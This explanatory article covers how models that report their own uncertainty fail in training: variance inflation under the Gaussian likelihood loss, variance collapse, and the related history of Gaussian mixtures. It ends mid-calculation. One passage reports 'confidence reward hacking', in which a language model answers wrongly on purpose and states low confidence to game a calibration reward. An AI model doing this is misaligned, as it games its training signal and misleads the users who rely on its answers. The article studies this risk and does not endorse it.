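# Failure modes when a model controls both its prediction and its reported uncertainty

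## Two outputs and one score

For each input, some machine-learning models output both a prediction and a statement of how uncertain it is. Training often scores the pair with a single number. That score can improve because the prediction got better, or because the stated uncertainty changed to fit a prediction that is as bad as before. This is an old problem for networks that predict physical quantities, and it has returned with language models trained to state their confidence.

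In *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, Brettin and Zanna (2026) predicted daily maximum temperatures at 1,501 weather stations from the air pressure at each station and the heights of two pressure levels above it. One type of network they compared outputs a temperature and an error bar, such as 20 °C give or take 2. This is a mean-variance network, a regression network (one that predicts a quantity rather than a category) that outputs a predicted mean and variance for each input. The design goes back to Nix and Weigend (1994).

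In the newer case, a language model answers a factual question and gives its confidence in the answer, such as 70%. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They prompted the model to reason, answer, list what might be wrong with the answer, and finish with its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

### What an error bar contains

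Suppose a station has four days on record with identical pressure readings and maximum temperatures of 17, 19, 21 and 23 °C. Their mean is 20 °C. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The natural error bar is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, about 2.2 °C.

A residual is the observed value minus the predicted one, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals. A network that predicts 20 for these days has a mean squared error of 5. No network with the same inputs can have a lower error, because it must give all four days the same prediction when their inputs are identical. A network that predicts 22 has residuals of −5, −3, −1 and 1, and a mean squared error of 9.

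Noise, the variation that the inputs do not explain, makes up 5 of that 9. The other 4 is the squared distance between 22 and 20, which the network could still remove. Noise is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and whatever more data or a better model would remove is called epistemic uncertainty.

A predicted variance does not come with this breakdown, because the network learns it from the residuals, which contain only the total. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give the general formula, in which the predicted variance is, on average, the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. A predicted variance of 9 could therefore reflect a perfect mean and a noise variance of 9, a mean that is off by 2 and a noise variance of 5, or a mean that is off by 3 and no noise. Variance inflation is any excess over the true noise variance that comes from errors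 in the mean.

Jiménez and colleagues show this on artificial data. In one region, the noise was close to zero but the curve was hard to learn. Their networks fit the curve poorly there and included the resulting error in their noise estimates. Increasing the training set from 50 points to 500 did not fix this. The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but this misses errors that all the networks share.

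Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained mean-variance networks to predict the energies of molecules. The training labels came from a fixed quantum-chemical calculation that gives the same energy every time for the same arrangement of atoms, so they contained no noise. The networks still predicted variances, which can only reflect variation in the energies that the networks failed to fit.

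### The Gaussian likelihood loss

Training needs a loss, a score for which lower is better. The standard one for mean-variance networks treats the two outputs as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its centre at the predicted mean μ and its width set by the predicted variance σ². The Gaussian likelihood loss (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the height of that curve at the value y that actually occurred. Apart from a constant, it is

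L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is the squared residual divided by twice the predicted variance. The same error adds less to the loss when the predicted variance is larger, so large errors can be "explained away", as *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) puts it. The first term grows with the predicted variance, which stops the network from predicting an enormous variance everywhere. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the mean squared error.

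On paper nothing is wrong with this. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, compare the loss with plain mean squared error and note that both have the same optimum for the mean, namely the true mean. The trouble lies in how training gets there, or fails to. Here is the average loss over the four days for some combinations of outputs:

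| Predicted mean | Predicted variance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 22 | 9 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.30 |

A network that starts in the first row, wrong and overconfident, can gain 2.0 by correcting the temperature or 2.9 by widening the error bar. Once it has widened the bar, it can still reach the best row by correcting the temperature and then narrowing the bar to fit, but this gains only another 0.3.

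### Scoring a stated probability

Scoring a right-or-wrong answer needs a different formula. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a penalty. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if every other stated probability has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

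The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

Take a model that is right on 70% of questions of some kind. If it states 0.9 every time, its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same sum for other reports gives:

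| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

The honest report scores best in both columns. For the Brier score, if the true probability is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when c equals p, and the second does not depend on c. The two rules differ most in the last row, because the Brier score for a single confident mistake is at most 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit.

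The temperature network and the language model are more similar than they look, because the Gaussian likelihood loss is the logarithmic score applied to a bell curve instead of a yes-or-no event. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, minimizing the logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, a standard method in classical statistics. Other proper scores also work for quantities. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) trained a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for temperatures in Germany 48 hours ahead. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred.

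The definition of propriety holds the event fixed and varies only the report. That suits a weather forecaster, who cannot make it rain to match the forecast. A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then rates, so it affects the event as well as the report, and the definition does not cover its effect on the event.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is ideally zero. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

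AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 0.6 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. If the same model instead stated 0.95 whenever it was right and 0.75 whenever it was wrong, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be 0.33, mostly because its confidence in wrong answers would be far too high. Real results fall in between. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts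 from several paragraphs, the model that Damani and colleagues trained to report its confidence reached an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

The same split exists for error bars, which are calibrated when the predicted variance matches the average squared residual. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) describes a forecasting network for Korean weather stations. For air pressure an hour ahead, one version predicted a standard deviation of 0.68 hectopascals, about twice the typical error of 0.35, because of a numerical floor under the predicted uncertainty. When Tolloso and colleagues tested their networks on molecular configurations with higher energies than any in training, the predicted uncertainties ranked the errors better than before, but the calibration error grew roughly four- to sevenfold.

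### Confidence as text, and the training behind it

Verbalized confidence is a probability of being correct that a language model writes as part of its response. A mean-variance network has a dedicated output for the variance, but a language model does not. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, and it produces the digits of "0.7" through the same process and with the same parameters as the answer. In the format that Damani and colleagues use, the number comes last, so the model generates it after its reasoning and answer, with both available as context. One can also estimate confidence from outside, for instance from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, but the model does not write that estimate itself.

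In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a model's final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes high-reward responses more likely. For HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact text match; for mathematics, they used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions. The model sees no reference solutions that demonstrate the reasoning, and the reward does not depend on how sure the model was. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and "I don't know" gets 0, like a wrong answer. This encourages guessing and tends to leave models overconfident.

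GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, 32 in the experiments of Damani and colleagues. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response:

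advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one response out of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to address this weakness. Damani and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation. With or without that division, each response gets a single advantage, so if it contains both an answer and a confidence, the same number is used to train both.

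### Which output moves?

Damani and colleagues train both outputs at once by subtracting the Brier score from the RLVR reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Suppose a model is right on 40% of its questions and states 0.9 on every one. Its average Brier penalty is 0.49. If it states 0.4 instead, the penalty falls to 0.24, so its reward rises by 0.25 per question with no change in accuracy. Learning to state a lower number seems much easier than raising accuracy from 40% to about 54%, which the model would have to do to gain as much while still stating 0.9.

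In this example the easy change is also a good one, because it corrects the model's severe overconfidence. Widening an error bar is also good when it covers real noise, but less so when it covers a mistake the network could have fixed. A language model can also answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence, which the temperature network cannot do. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a badly designed reward can reward this behavior, which the paper calls confidence reward hacking. In all these cases a single optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, sets both outputs. Which of them does it change to improve the score?

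## How a large predicted variance hides hard examples

The gradients of the loss determine which output of a mean-variance network changes during training. A gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as an output or a parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradients and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so change slows as the gradient shrinks and nearly stops when it approaches zero.

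### The two gradients

Write v for the predicted variance, so that the loss for one example is

L = ½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

The mean μ appears only in the second term, and the derivative with respect to it is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v

The variance appears in both terms. The first contributes 1/(2v) and the second −(y − μ)²/(2v²), which add up to

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

Under the Gaussian likelihood loss, the gradient for the predicted mean μ is the error μ − y divided by the predicted variance v, which is inverse-variance weighting. Half the squared error has the gradient μ − y. For a single example, both losses pull the mean in the same direction, but the pull from the Gaussian likelihood loss gets weaker as v grows. The gradient for v is negative when v is smaller than (μ − y)², so training raises v. It is positive when v is larger, so training lowers v, and zero when the two are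 equal.

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to choose its outputs separately for every input, the average loss is lowest when the network predicts the true mean and variance. Averaged over the values of y that can occur for one input, the gradient for the mean is the difference between μ and the true mean, divided by v. This is zero only at the true mean, whatever the variance. Once the mean is right, the average gradient for the variance is zero only when v equals the noise variance. A large predicted variance cannot fully make up for a wrong mean. If the mean is off by d and the variance has adjusted to fit, the average loss is ½ log(noise variance + d²) + ½, which always falls as d shrinks.

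The gradients also show why training can inflate the variance on the way to this optimum. At the weather station, the network that predicts 22 °C with a variance of 1 has an average squared residual of 9. The gradient is (1 − 9)/2 = −4 for the variance and 2 for the mean, so the variance would move faster if training adjusted these two numbers directly. At a variance of 9, the gradient for the same wrong mean is only 2/9, or about 0.22. If the mean still reaches the correct value of 20, the variance should then fall to the noise variance of 5, but its gradient is only (9 − 5)/162, or about 0.02. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance, which speeds up this fall but doesn't change the gradient for the mean.

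For a single station, this would only slow training, because the weak gradient still points towards 20 and no other example competes with it. But a real network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so a change that improves the prediction for one example can make another worse or leave it unimproved.

### How easy examples take over

Take two examples with residuals of 0.01 and 1, and suppose that the network has already matched each predicted variance to the squared residual. The sizes of the gradients for the mean are then:

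| | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.01 | 1 |
| Predicted variance | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Gradient under squared error | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gradient under Gaussian likelihood loss | 100 | 1 |

The hard example's gradient here is 1 under both losses. The easy example's gradient is 0.01 under squared error but 100 under the Gaussian likelihood loss, so switching to the likelihood loss shrinks the hard example's share of the total. The shared parameters follow the sum of the gradients, and popular optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps according to how large recent gradients were. If the easy examples produce huge gradients, the hard ones have little effect on the parameters.

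When the predicted variance matches a squared residual r², the Gaussian likelihood loss is log r + ½. Halving the residual then always lowers the loss by log 2, about 0.69, whether the residual falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.01 to 0.005. With halved squared error, the first improvement lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by 0.0000375. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss can therefore gain as much by refining a nearly perfect prediction as by correcting a serious error.

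A large predicted variance can reinforce itself. Early in training, the network fits some inputs better than others. On the poorly fit inputs, the residuals are large and the predicted variance rises to match them, which weakens the gradient for the mean. The variance falls on the well-fit inputs, so their gradient gets stronger and updates to the shared parameters mostly improve predictions that are already good. The fit on the hard inputs therefore stays poor, which keeps their variance high and their gradient weak. The imbalance grows as the fit on the easy inputs improves further.

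### A sine wave that the network could not learn

Seitzer and colleagues made this diagnosis in 2022. Researchers already knew that the Gaussian likelihood loss can produce overconfident variances, and that training can become unstable when the gradient for one output depends on the other output. Seitzer and colleagues argued that poor mean predictions were an equally important problem, and demonstrated the problem on a task that should be easy.

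Seitzer and colleagues used 1,000 evenly spaced points along twelve periods of a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, trained on squared error, found the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood loss, the same kind of network still fitted the curve badly after 10 million updates, across random starting points. In a separate test with other optimizers and 2 million updates, no setting brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable given the noise. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat. The networks had the capacity to represent the curve, since they learned it under squared error and also under β-NLL, the modified loss that Seitzer and colleagues proposed as a repair.

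The network first learns roughly the best straight line through the wave and sets the variance to match the residuals. This fit is stable because the wave lies above the line as often as below it, so the gradients on the predicted mean cancel. Random differences between training batches eventually upset the balance, and the network starts to fit the wave from the left.

At that point the newly fitted points have almost no error left, so under squared error most of the gradient comes from the points that still need fitting. Under the Gaussian likelihood loss, by contrast, the predicted variance on the fitted part can fall from about 0.08, the mean squared error of the straight line, to the noise variance of 0.0001. A residual there then has about 800 times the weight of an equal residual on the unfitted part.

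Seitzer and colleagues also looked at the features in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes both outputs. Fitting a curve with many bends requires features that respond differently in different places. The features were nearly linear everywhere at first, then became more varied in the regions that the network later fitted well. They stayed close to linear in the region where it remained stuck. That region lacked the features that would have made it easier to fit, and its gradient was too small to create them.

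Inverse-variance weighting can be understood as biased sampling. For the mean, the Gaussian likelihood loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as squared error on a dataset where each example is drawn with probability proportional to 1/v. In the sine experiment, ordinary training draws each of the 1,000 points with probability 0.001. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the effective probability fell to about 0.00001 for points in the badly fitted region, so these points had almost no effect on the mean even though they were still in the training set.

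This effective dataset keeps changing as the variances change, which makes training hard to monitor. The average error can level off while the network is still improving its predictions on points whose errors are too small to affect the average. A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned all it can.

### When the neglected examples matter most

After the toy sine wave problem, Seitzer and colleagues tested the loss on simulated physical tasks. In one, an agent slides an object along a line. The network receives the positions and velocities of both, along with the agent's movement command, and predicts how far the object will move next. The training and test sets each had 60,000 examples. The network trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss, which also predicted a variance, had a root mean squared error of 0.0192, almost three times the 0.0068 of the network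 trained with squared error.

Training with squared error produced a distribution of error sizes with a single broad peak. Training with the Gaussian likelihood loss produced several peaks, with very small errors on the easy examples and a long tail of large errors on the hard ones, for which the network predicted a high variance. Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples in the tail were the most important ones to predict correctly, because they captured the non-trivial interactions between the bodies. Presumably these are the moments when the agent touches the object. The agent moved at random, so it would often leave the object alone, and it is easy to predict that an untouched object will stay where it is.

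The second task was to predict how an object moves when a robot arm picks it up. The error was 0.00163 with the Gaussian likelihood loss and 0.00103 with squared error. Seitzer and colleagues tracked the effective sampling probabilities of 2,000 training examples and compared them with the probabilities implied by the residuals of a network trained on squared error. The effective probabilities were far more uneven than differences in difficulty between examples would explain, and some examples had almost no chance of being drawn.

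Results on the robot task also confirm that the optimum of the log-likelihood loss does not cause the failure. Networks trained with β-NLL reached an average test log-likelihood of 24.7, compared with 18.7 for networks trained on the log-likelihood itself, although the latter varied a lot between runs. If standard training had found the optimum of its own loss, we would not expect training with a different loss to score better on it.

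### Noise or difficulty?

Five years earlier, Kendall and Gal (2017) had described the same weighting as an advantage in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained networks to estimate the distance to every point in an image and to label each pixel by the kind of object it shows. Some of these predictions are inherently uncertain. A featureless wall, for example, gives few clues about its distance. If the network predicts a high variance for such inputs, they have less influence on the loss. Kendall and Gal called this learned loss attenuation and compared it to the robust loss functions that statisticians use to limit the effect of outliers. It also lets the network reduce the influence of wrong labels. The paper reported improvements of 1–3% over baselines without it.

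Kendall and Gal considered whether a network might discount its data by predicting a large variance, and pointed to the log-variance term as the safeguard. That term stops the network from discounting all its data, but the network can still discount a hard part of the data while fitting the rest closely, which is the problem Seitzer and colleagues found. This happens because, for given residuals, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches them.

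Weighting data by inverse variance makes statistical sense when the variance really is noise. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, with noise variances of 1 and 100. The plain average of their readings has an error variance of (1 + 100)/4, or about 25, which is much worse than using the good thermometer alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces the error variance to 0.99, slightly better than the good thermometer's 1.

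Now suppose that the second thermometer is accurate and only looks noisy because the network has not learned to read its scale. The residuals and the predicted variance are just as large, but the low weight reduces the influence of examples the network could learn from. The loss cannot distinguish the two cases. Inverse-variance weighting helps to the extent that the predicted variance reflects noise, but hurts to the extent that it reflects errors the network could still remove. Seitzer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They add that the user has to decide how much the uncertain examples matter, so no single loss suits every task.

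Kendall and Gal argued that noise would dominate in practice because vision datasets are often large enough to remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. But a large dataset removes this uncertainty only once the network has learned from it. The 1,000 points on the sine wave were enough to learn the curve, as training with squared error showed, yet most of the predicted variance in the stuck region was removable error. The same is true of almost any network on almost any dataset early in training. The weighting is already active then, although it is most trustworthy at the end of a successful run.

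### How common is the failure?

In the 2022 paper's wider tests, the gap between squared error and the Gaussian likelihood loss varied greatly between datasets. On each of twelve standard regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine repository, squared error gave the lowest average error or one statistically indistinguishable from the lowest. The Gaussian likelihood loss did so on five. Its average error was more than twice as high as that of squared error for the energy needs of simulated buildings (2.25 against 0.92) and about five times as high for a simulated ship engine (0.0021 against 0.0004). For human ratings of wine, the two losses did not differ reliably. When Seitzer and colleagues estimated distances in indoor photographs, the task closest to Kendall and Gal's, the Gaussian likelihood loss was only 2% worse than squared error.

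This pattern makes sense if the harm comes from differences in predicted variance between examples. If the predicted variance were the same for every example, the weighting would not change their relative influence. Simulators produce data with little or no noise, so the variance on easy examples can become very small and their weight very large. Tasters disagree about all kinds of wine, which keeps the variance from getting very small for any of them. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics paper, suggests that a reformulated loss that separates the two gradients may help only where the noise varies across the training set.

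Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, doubt that the optimization failure is common. They generally did not observe it when they trained modern networks on thirteen tasks: predicting ten properties of molecules, the ages of people in photographs, house prices in California, and the release years of songs. They compared the plain Gaussian likelihood loss with training that assumes a constant variance, which is equivalent to squared error for the mean. The network that predicted a variance for each input had a lower average error on six tasks, a higher one on five, and the same error on two.

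Jordahn and colleagues suggest that the poor mean comes from the rule for when to stop training. Researchers often keep the version of a network that does best on validation data, which are examples set aside during training. If they judge it by the Gaussian likelihood loss, they may stop too soon, because variances that are too small can make that loss worse while the mean is still improving. The poor mean then looks like an optimization problem. Jordahn and colleagues instead judged their networks by the accuracy of the mean, then used held-out data to correct the scale of the variances, which had shrunk almost to zero.

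Part of the damage in some of the earlier experiments might disappear under a different stopping rule. For the object-sliding and robot tasks, Seitzer and colleagues kept the networks with the best validation likelihood, and they used the same criterion to choose the learning rate for the twelve standard datasets. But early stopping cannot explain the sine-wave result, where the error was still high after 100 times as many updates as training with squared error needed. Network size is not a sufficient explanation either. Jordahn and colleagues limit their argument to networks with enough capacity to fit every training example, but the sine-wave network had about 17,000 parameters for 1,000 points.

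Jordahn and colleagues' own results also show slight signs of harm. On four closely related molecular energies, the plain Gaussian likelihood loss gave errors 4–7% higher than constant-variance training, and the gaps were larger than the variation between runs would suggest. The labels are calculated and contain no measurement noise, so one would expect inverse-variance weighting to do harm here. But the labels for the other molecular properties also contain no measurement noise, and the Gaussian likelihood loss did better on some of those, so a lack of noise evidently does not guarantee failure.

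These experiments don't settle the question for small datasets, because the molecular networks had roughly 100,000 training examples. *CAAL* (2026) describes a system that chooses which atmospheric data to have labelled next, and warns that raising the variance on difficult examples is especially problematic in the early rounds, when there are few labels. The system therefore trains the mean on squared error.

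A large predicted variance can also suppress learning on rare targets. A collection of face photographs, for example, may include thousands of people in their thirties but only a handful in their nineties. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) derives this suppression for such data, proving that training drives the predicted variance towards e² for a fixed residual e. The gradient for the mean then approaches 1/|e|, which shrinks as the residual grows. Rare targets tend to have large residuals, so they get the weakest training signal even though they need the most correction.

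The derivation is sound, but the measured effect is small. On the rarest ages in AgeDB, a set of face photographs, the average error was 14.3 years with the Gaussian likelihood loss and 13.4 with squared error. On IMDB-WIKI, a larger set, the errors were 25.8 and 25.5 years. On a third dataset, on the activity of virus proteins, they were 7.9 and 7.4. On IMDB-WIKI, the Gaussian likelihood loss raised the error by about 1% for the rarest ages and 3% for the common ones, so the extra error was not concentrated on rare targets.

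Another comparison by Zhou and colleagues isolates the effect of suppression better. They trained two versions of a network with an added loss term that organizes its internal features. One version used the Gaussian likelihood loss, and the other trained the mean on squared error, so that the predicted variance could not weaken the mean's gradient. The second version did not do clearly better on rare targets, as it should have if suppression were the main obstacle. It did slightly worse on both sets of photographs (24.6 against 24.3 years and 12.2 against 11.9) and slightly better on the proteins (4.11 against 4.16).

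A rough calculation suggests why the effect is much weaker here than on the sine wave. With squared error, the average error on AgeDB is about twice as large for the rarest ages as for common ones. If the variances matched these errors, a rare example would have about a quarter of the weight of a common one. On IMDB-WIKI, where the errors differ more, it would have about a thirteenth, compared with one 800th on the sine wave. Seitzer and colleagues expected learning in the hard region to stop completely only when the noise in the easy region is much smaller than the hard region's errors, or when easy points greatly outnumber hard ones. Easy photographs do greatly outnumber hard ones, but age estimates are far too uncertain to meet the first condition.

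Learning a variance appears to improve the predictions in some cases. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) adapted three existing forecasting networks to predict a scale as well as a price, and tested them on five electricity markets. Across two measures of error, the adapted networks had lower error than the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network.

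These results do not show that the plain Gaussian likelihood loss is safe. The two Gaussian networks used β-NLL at a setting that divides the error by the predicted standard deviation instead of the variance, so the weighting was milder. Every figure also comes from a single training run, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. The third network used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the Gaussian. Its loss divides the absolute error by the predicted scale, and for residuals of 0.01 and 1 with matching scales, the gradients are again 100 and 1. This network improved the most, which is evidence that strong weighting can be compatible with good predictions, although part of the gain may come from other changes. Cataldo searched for new training settings for the adapted networks but reused the original developers' settings for the baselines. When both versions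 of one Gaussian network were trained with the original settings, the adapted version still had a 3% lower squared error.

Cataldo contrasts this with a 2023 study by Stirn and colleagues, which found that learning a variance made the predictions of four smaller networks worse. Cataldo's explanation is that electricity prices go through calm and volatile periods, which gives the network real variation in the noise to learn, while the networks in the earlier study had no such signal. This would make electricity prices an example of the useful attenuation that Kendall and Gal described, but Cataldo has not yet tested the method on data with constant volatility.

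## How the variance collapses or absorbs the signal

With unlimited data, the Gaussian likelihood loss is lowest at the true mean and variance. But training sets are finite, and many modern networks are large enough to fit every training point exactly, including the noise. Such a network can lower the loss without limit.

### One perfectly fitted point

Suppose the predicted mean equals the observed value exactly. The term that divides the squared error by the variance is then zero, and the loss for that point is just ½ log v. Normally the squared-error term keeps the variance from shrinking too far. Without it, nothing does:

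| Predicted variance | Loss | Gradient for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | −4.61 | 5,000 |

Every hundredfold cut in the variance lowers the loss by another 2.30. Jordahn and colleagues point out that the gradient also grows as the variance shrinks, so the variance falls faster and faster. If the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, the gradient for that output stays at ½, and the variance falls more steadily but still without limit.

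In variance collapse, the predicted variance shrinks towards zero on training examples that the mean has fitted exactly. In practice the residuals may only get close to zero, but each tenfold reduction still lowers the loss by 2.30 once the variance has adjusted.

At the weather station, more precise pressure readings would probably show slight differences between the four days. A flexible network could use them to predict 17, 19, 21 and 23 °C exactly, each with a variance near zero. But the next day's temperature would still be noisy. If the network predicted 21 °C with a variance of 0.0001 and the temperature turned out to be 19 °C, the loss would be about 20,000, compared with 0.9 for a prediction of 20 °C with a variance of 5.

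In principle, one perfectly fitted point can send the average training loss to minus infinity, but the loss falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the variance. In a training set of 1,000 points, a single point would need a variance of about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ to lower the average by 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent a number that small. One point can still destabilize training through its huge gradients, but a large drop in the average loss requires a close fit to many points.

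### The same singularity in older statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks, in Gaussian mixtures. These models assume that each observation comes from one of several bell curves, whose centres and widths must be estimated. *Inference for Normal Mixtures in Mean and Variance* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2007) explains how the estimation breaks down. If one curve is centred exactly on an observation and its width shrinks to zero, its height there grows without limit, while the other curves still cover the remaining observations. The likelihood therefore goes to infinity, whatever the sample size. The paper credits this result to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) and Day (1969). *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions* (Hathaway, 1985) calls the task an "ill-posed optimization problem".

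If a single bell curve has to fit all the data, the likelihood can't grow without limit as long as the observations differ, because narrowing the curve around one observation would make the others extremely improbable. The likelihood can grow without limit only if the variance can shrink for some observations without shrinking for the rest. A mixture allows this because each curve has its own width, and a mean-variance network allows it because the variance depends on the input.

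Even a model with few parameters can fail this way. In *Degeneracy in Heteroscedastic Regression Models*, Li and Chan (2000) studied ordinary regression with unequal variances and found that a badly specified model can give some observations an estimated variance of zero, regardless of the values observed. This can happen, for example, when the mean and the variance each have a parameter that affects only one observation. The mean then fits that observation exactly, and its variance can fall to zero without affecting the other observations.

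Mixtures can still be useful when the likelihood is infinite. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) recounts a 1978 proof by Kiefer that the likelihood also has a well-behaved local maximum, which approaches the true parameters as the amount of data grows. However, this maximum is hard to reach. Biernacki and Chrétien showed in 2003 that once the standard fitting algorithm gets close to a degenerate solution, it moves towards that solution and diverges extremely fast. The likelihood can also have other high local maxima with very small variances, which are of little practical use.

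The usual remedies are to assume that all the curves have the same variance or to limit the ratio between the smallest and largest variances, as *Strong consistency of pseudo-likelihood parameter estimator for univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2025) describes. Chen and colleagues prefer a penalty that becomes severe only when a variance approaches zero, because a fixed limit might exclude the true values.

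### A flat mean with flexible error bars

Regularizing a neural network's mean, by adding a penalty that favours simpler functions, can keep it from fitting the training data too closely, but it can also make the mean underfit. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports that even a tiny amount of regularization on the mean can lead the network to predict a constant. The variance then fits every residual as if it were noise.

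Suppose the readings in the four-day example are precise enough to tell the days apart. A network that predicts 20 °C for all of them has residuals of −3, −1, 1 and 3. With one shared variance of 5, its average loss is 1.30. With separate variances of 9, 1, 1 and 9, the loss falls to 1.05, although the predictions still don't distinguish warmer days from cooler ones. The result would be the same even if the pressure readings fully explained the differences in temperature. The network would then be treating predictable differences as noise, and its constant mean would incur no regularization penalty.

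### Two regularization strengths, five regions

Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped out when each extreme occurs. They used one network for the mean and another for the precision, which is the inverse of the variance, and trained them on

ρ × (likelihood loss) + (1 − ρ) × [γ × (mean penalty) + (1 − γ) × (precision penalty)]

Each penalty is the sum of one network's squared parameters. ρ sets the weight of the data relative to regularization, and γ sets the share of the regularization that falls on the mean network. Both lie between 0 and 1, so every combination is a point in the unit square. At ρ = 1, training is plain maximum likelihood without regularization.

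Wong-Toi and colleagues call this square a phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They distinguish five regions, where U stands for underfitting and O for overfitting:

| Region | Regularization | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_I | So strong that the data hardly count | Constant | Constant |
| U_II | Strong on the mean | Flat | Adapts to the residuals |
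| O_I | Weak overall, or weak on the mean | Passes through the training points | Close to zero |
| O_II | Enough on the mean, little on the precision | Does not overfit, but leaves large residuals | Matches every residual |
| S | Balanced | Follows the pattern | Follows the noise |

The variance collapses in O_I. In U_II and O_II, it absorbs the variation that the mean leaves unexplained. Only S gives useful values for both the mean and the variance.

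When regularization is weak, a small change in the settings can abruptly switch the network between an overfitted mean and a flat one. The switch is clearest in how steeply the predicted mean varies with the input, while the error of the mean changes more gradually.

Wong-Toi and colleagues leave the explanation of the boundaries to future work, but a simplified calculation suggests why one might be sharp. Let the mean start flat and reproduce a fraction a of each target's distance from the flat line, and let the variance always match the remaining residuals. The likelihood loss is then log(1 − a) plus a constant. Add a penalty of λa² for moving away from the flat line. The slope of the total is

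2λa − 1/(1 − a)

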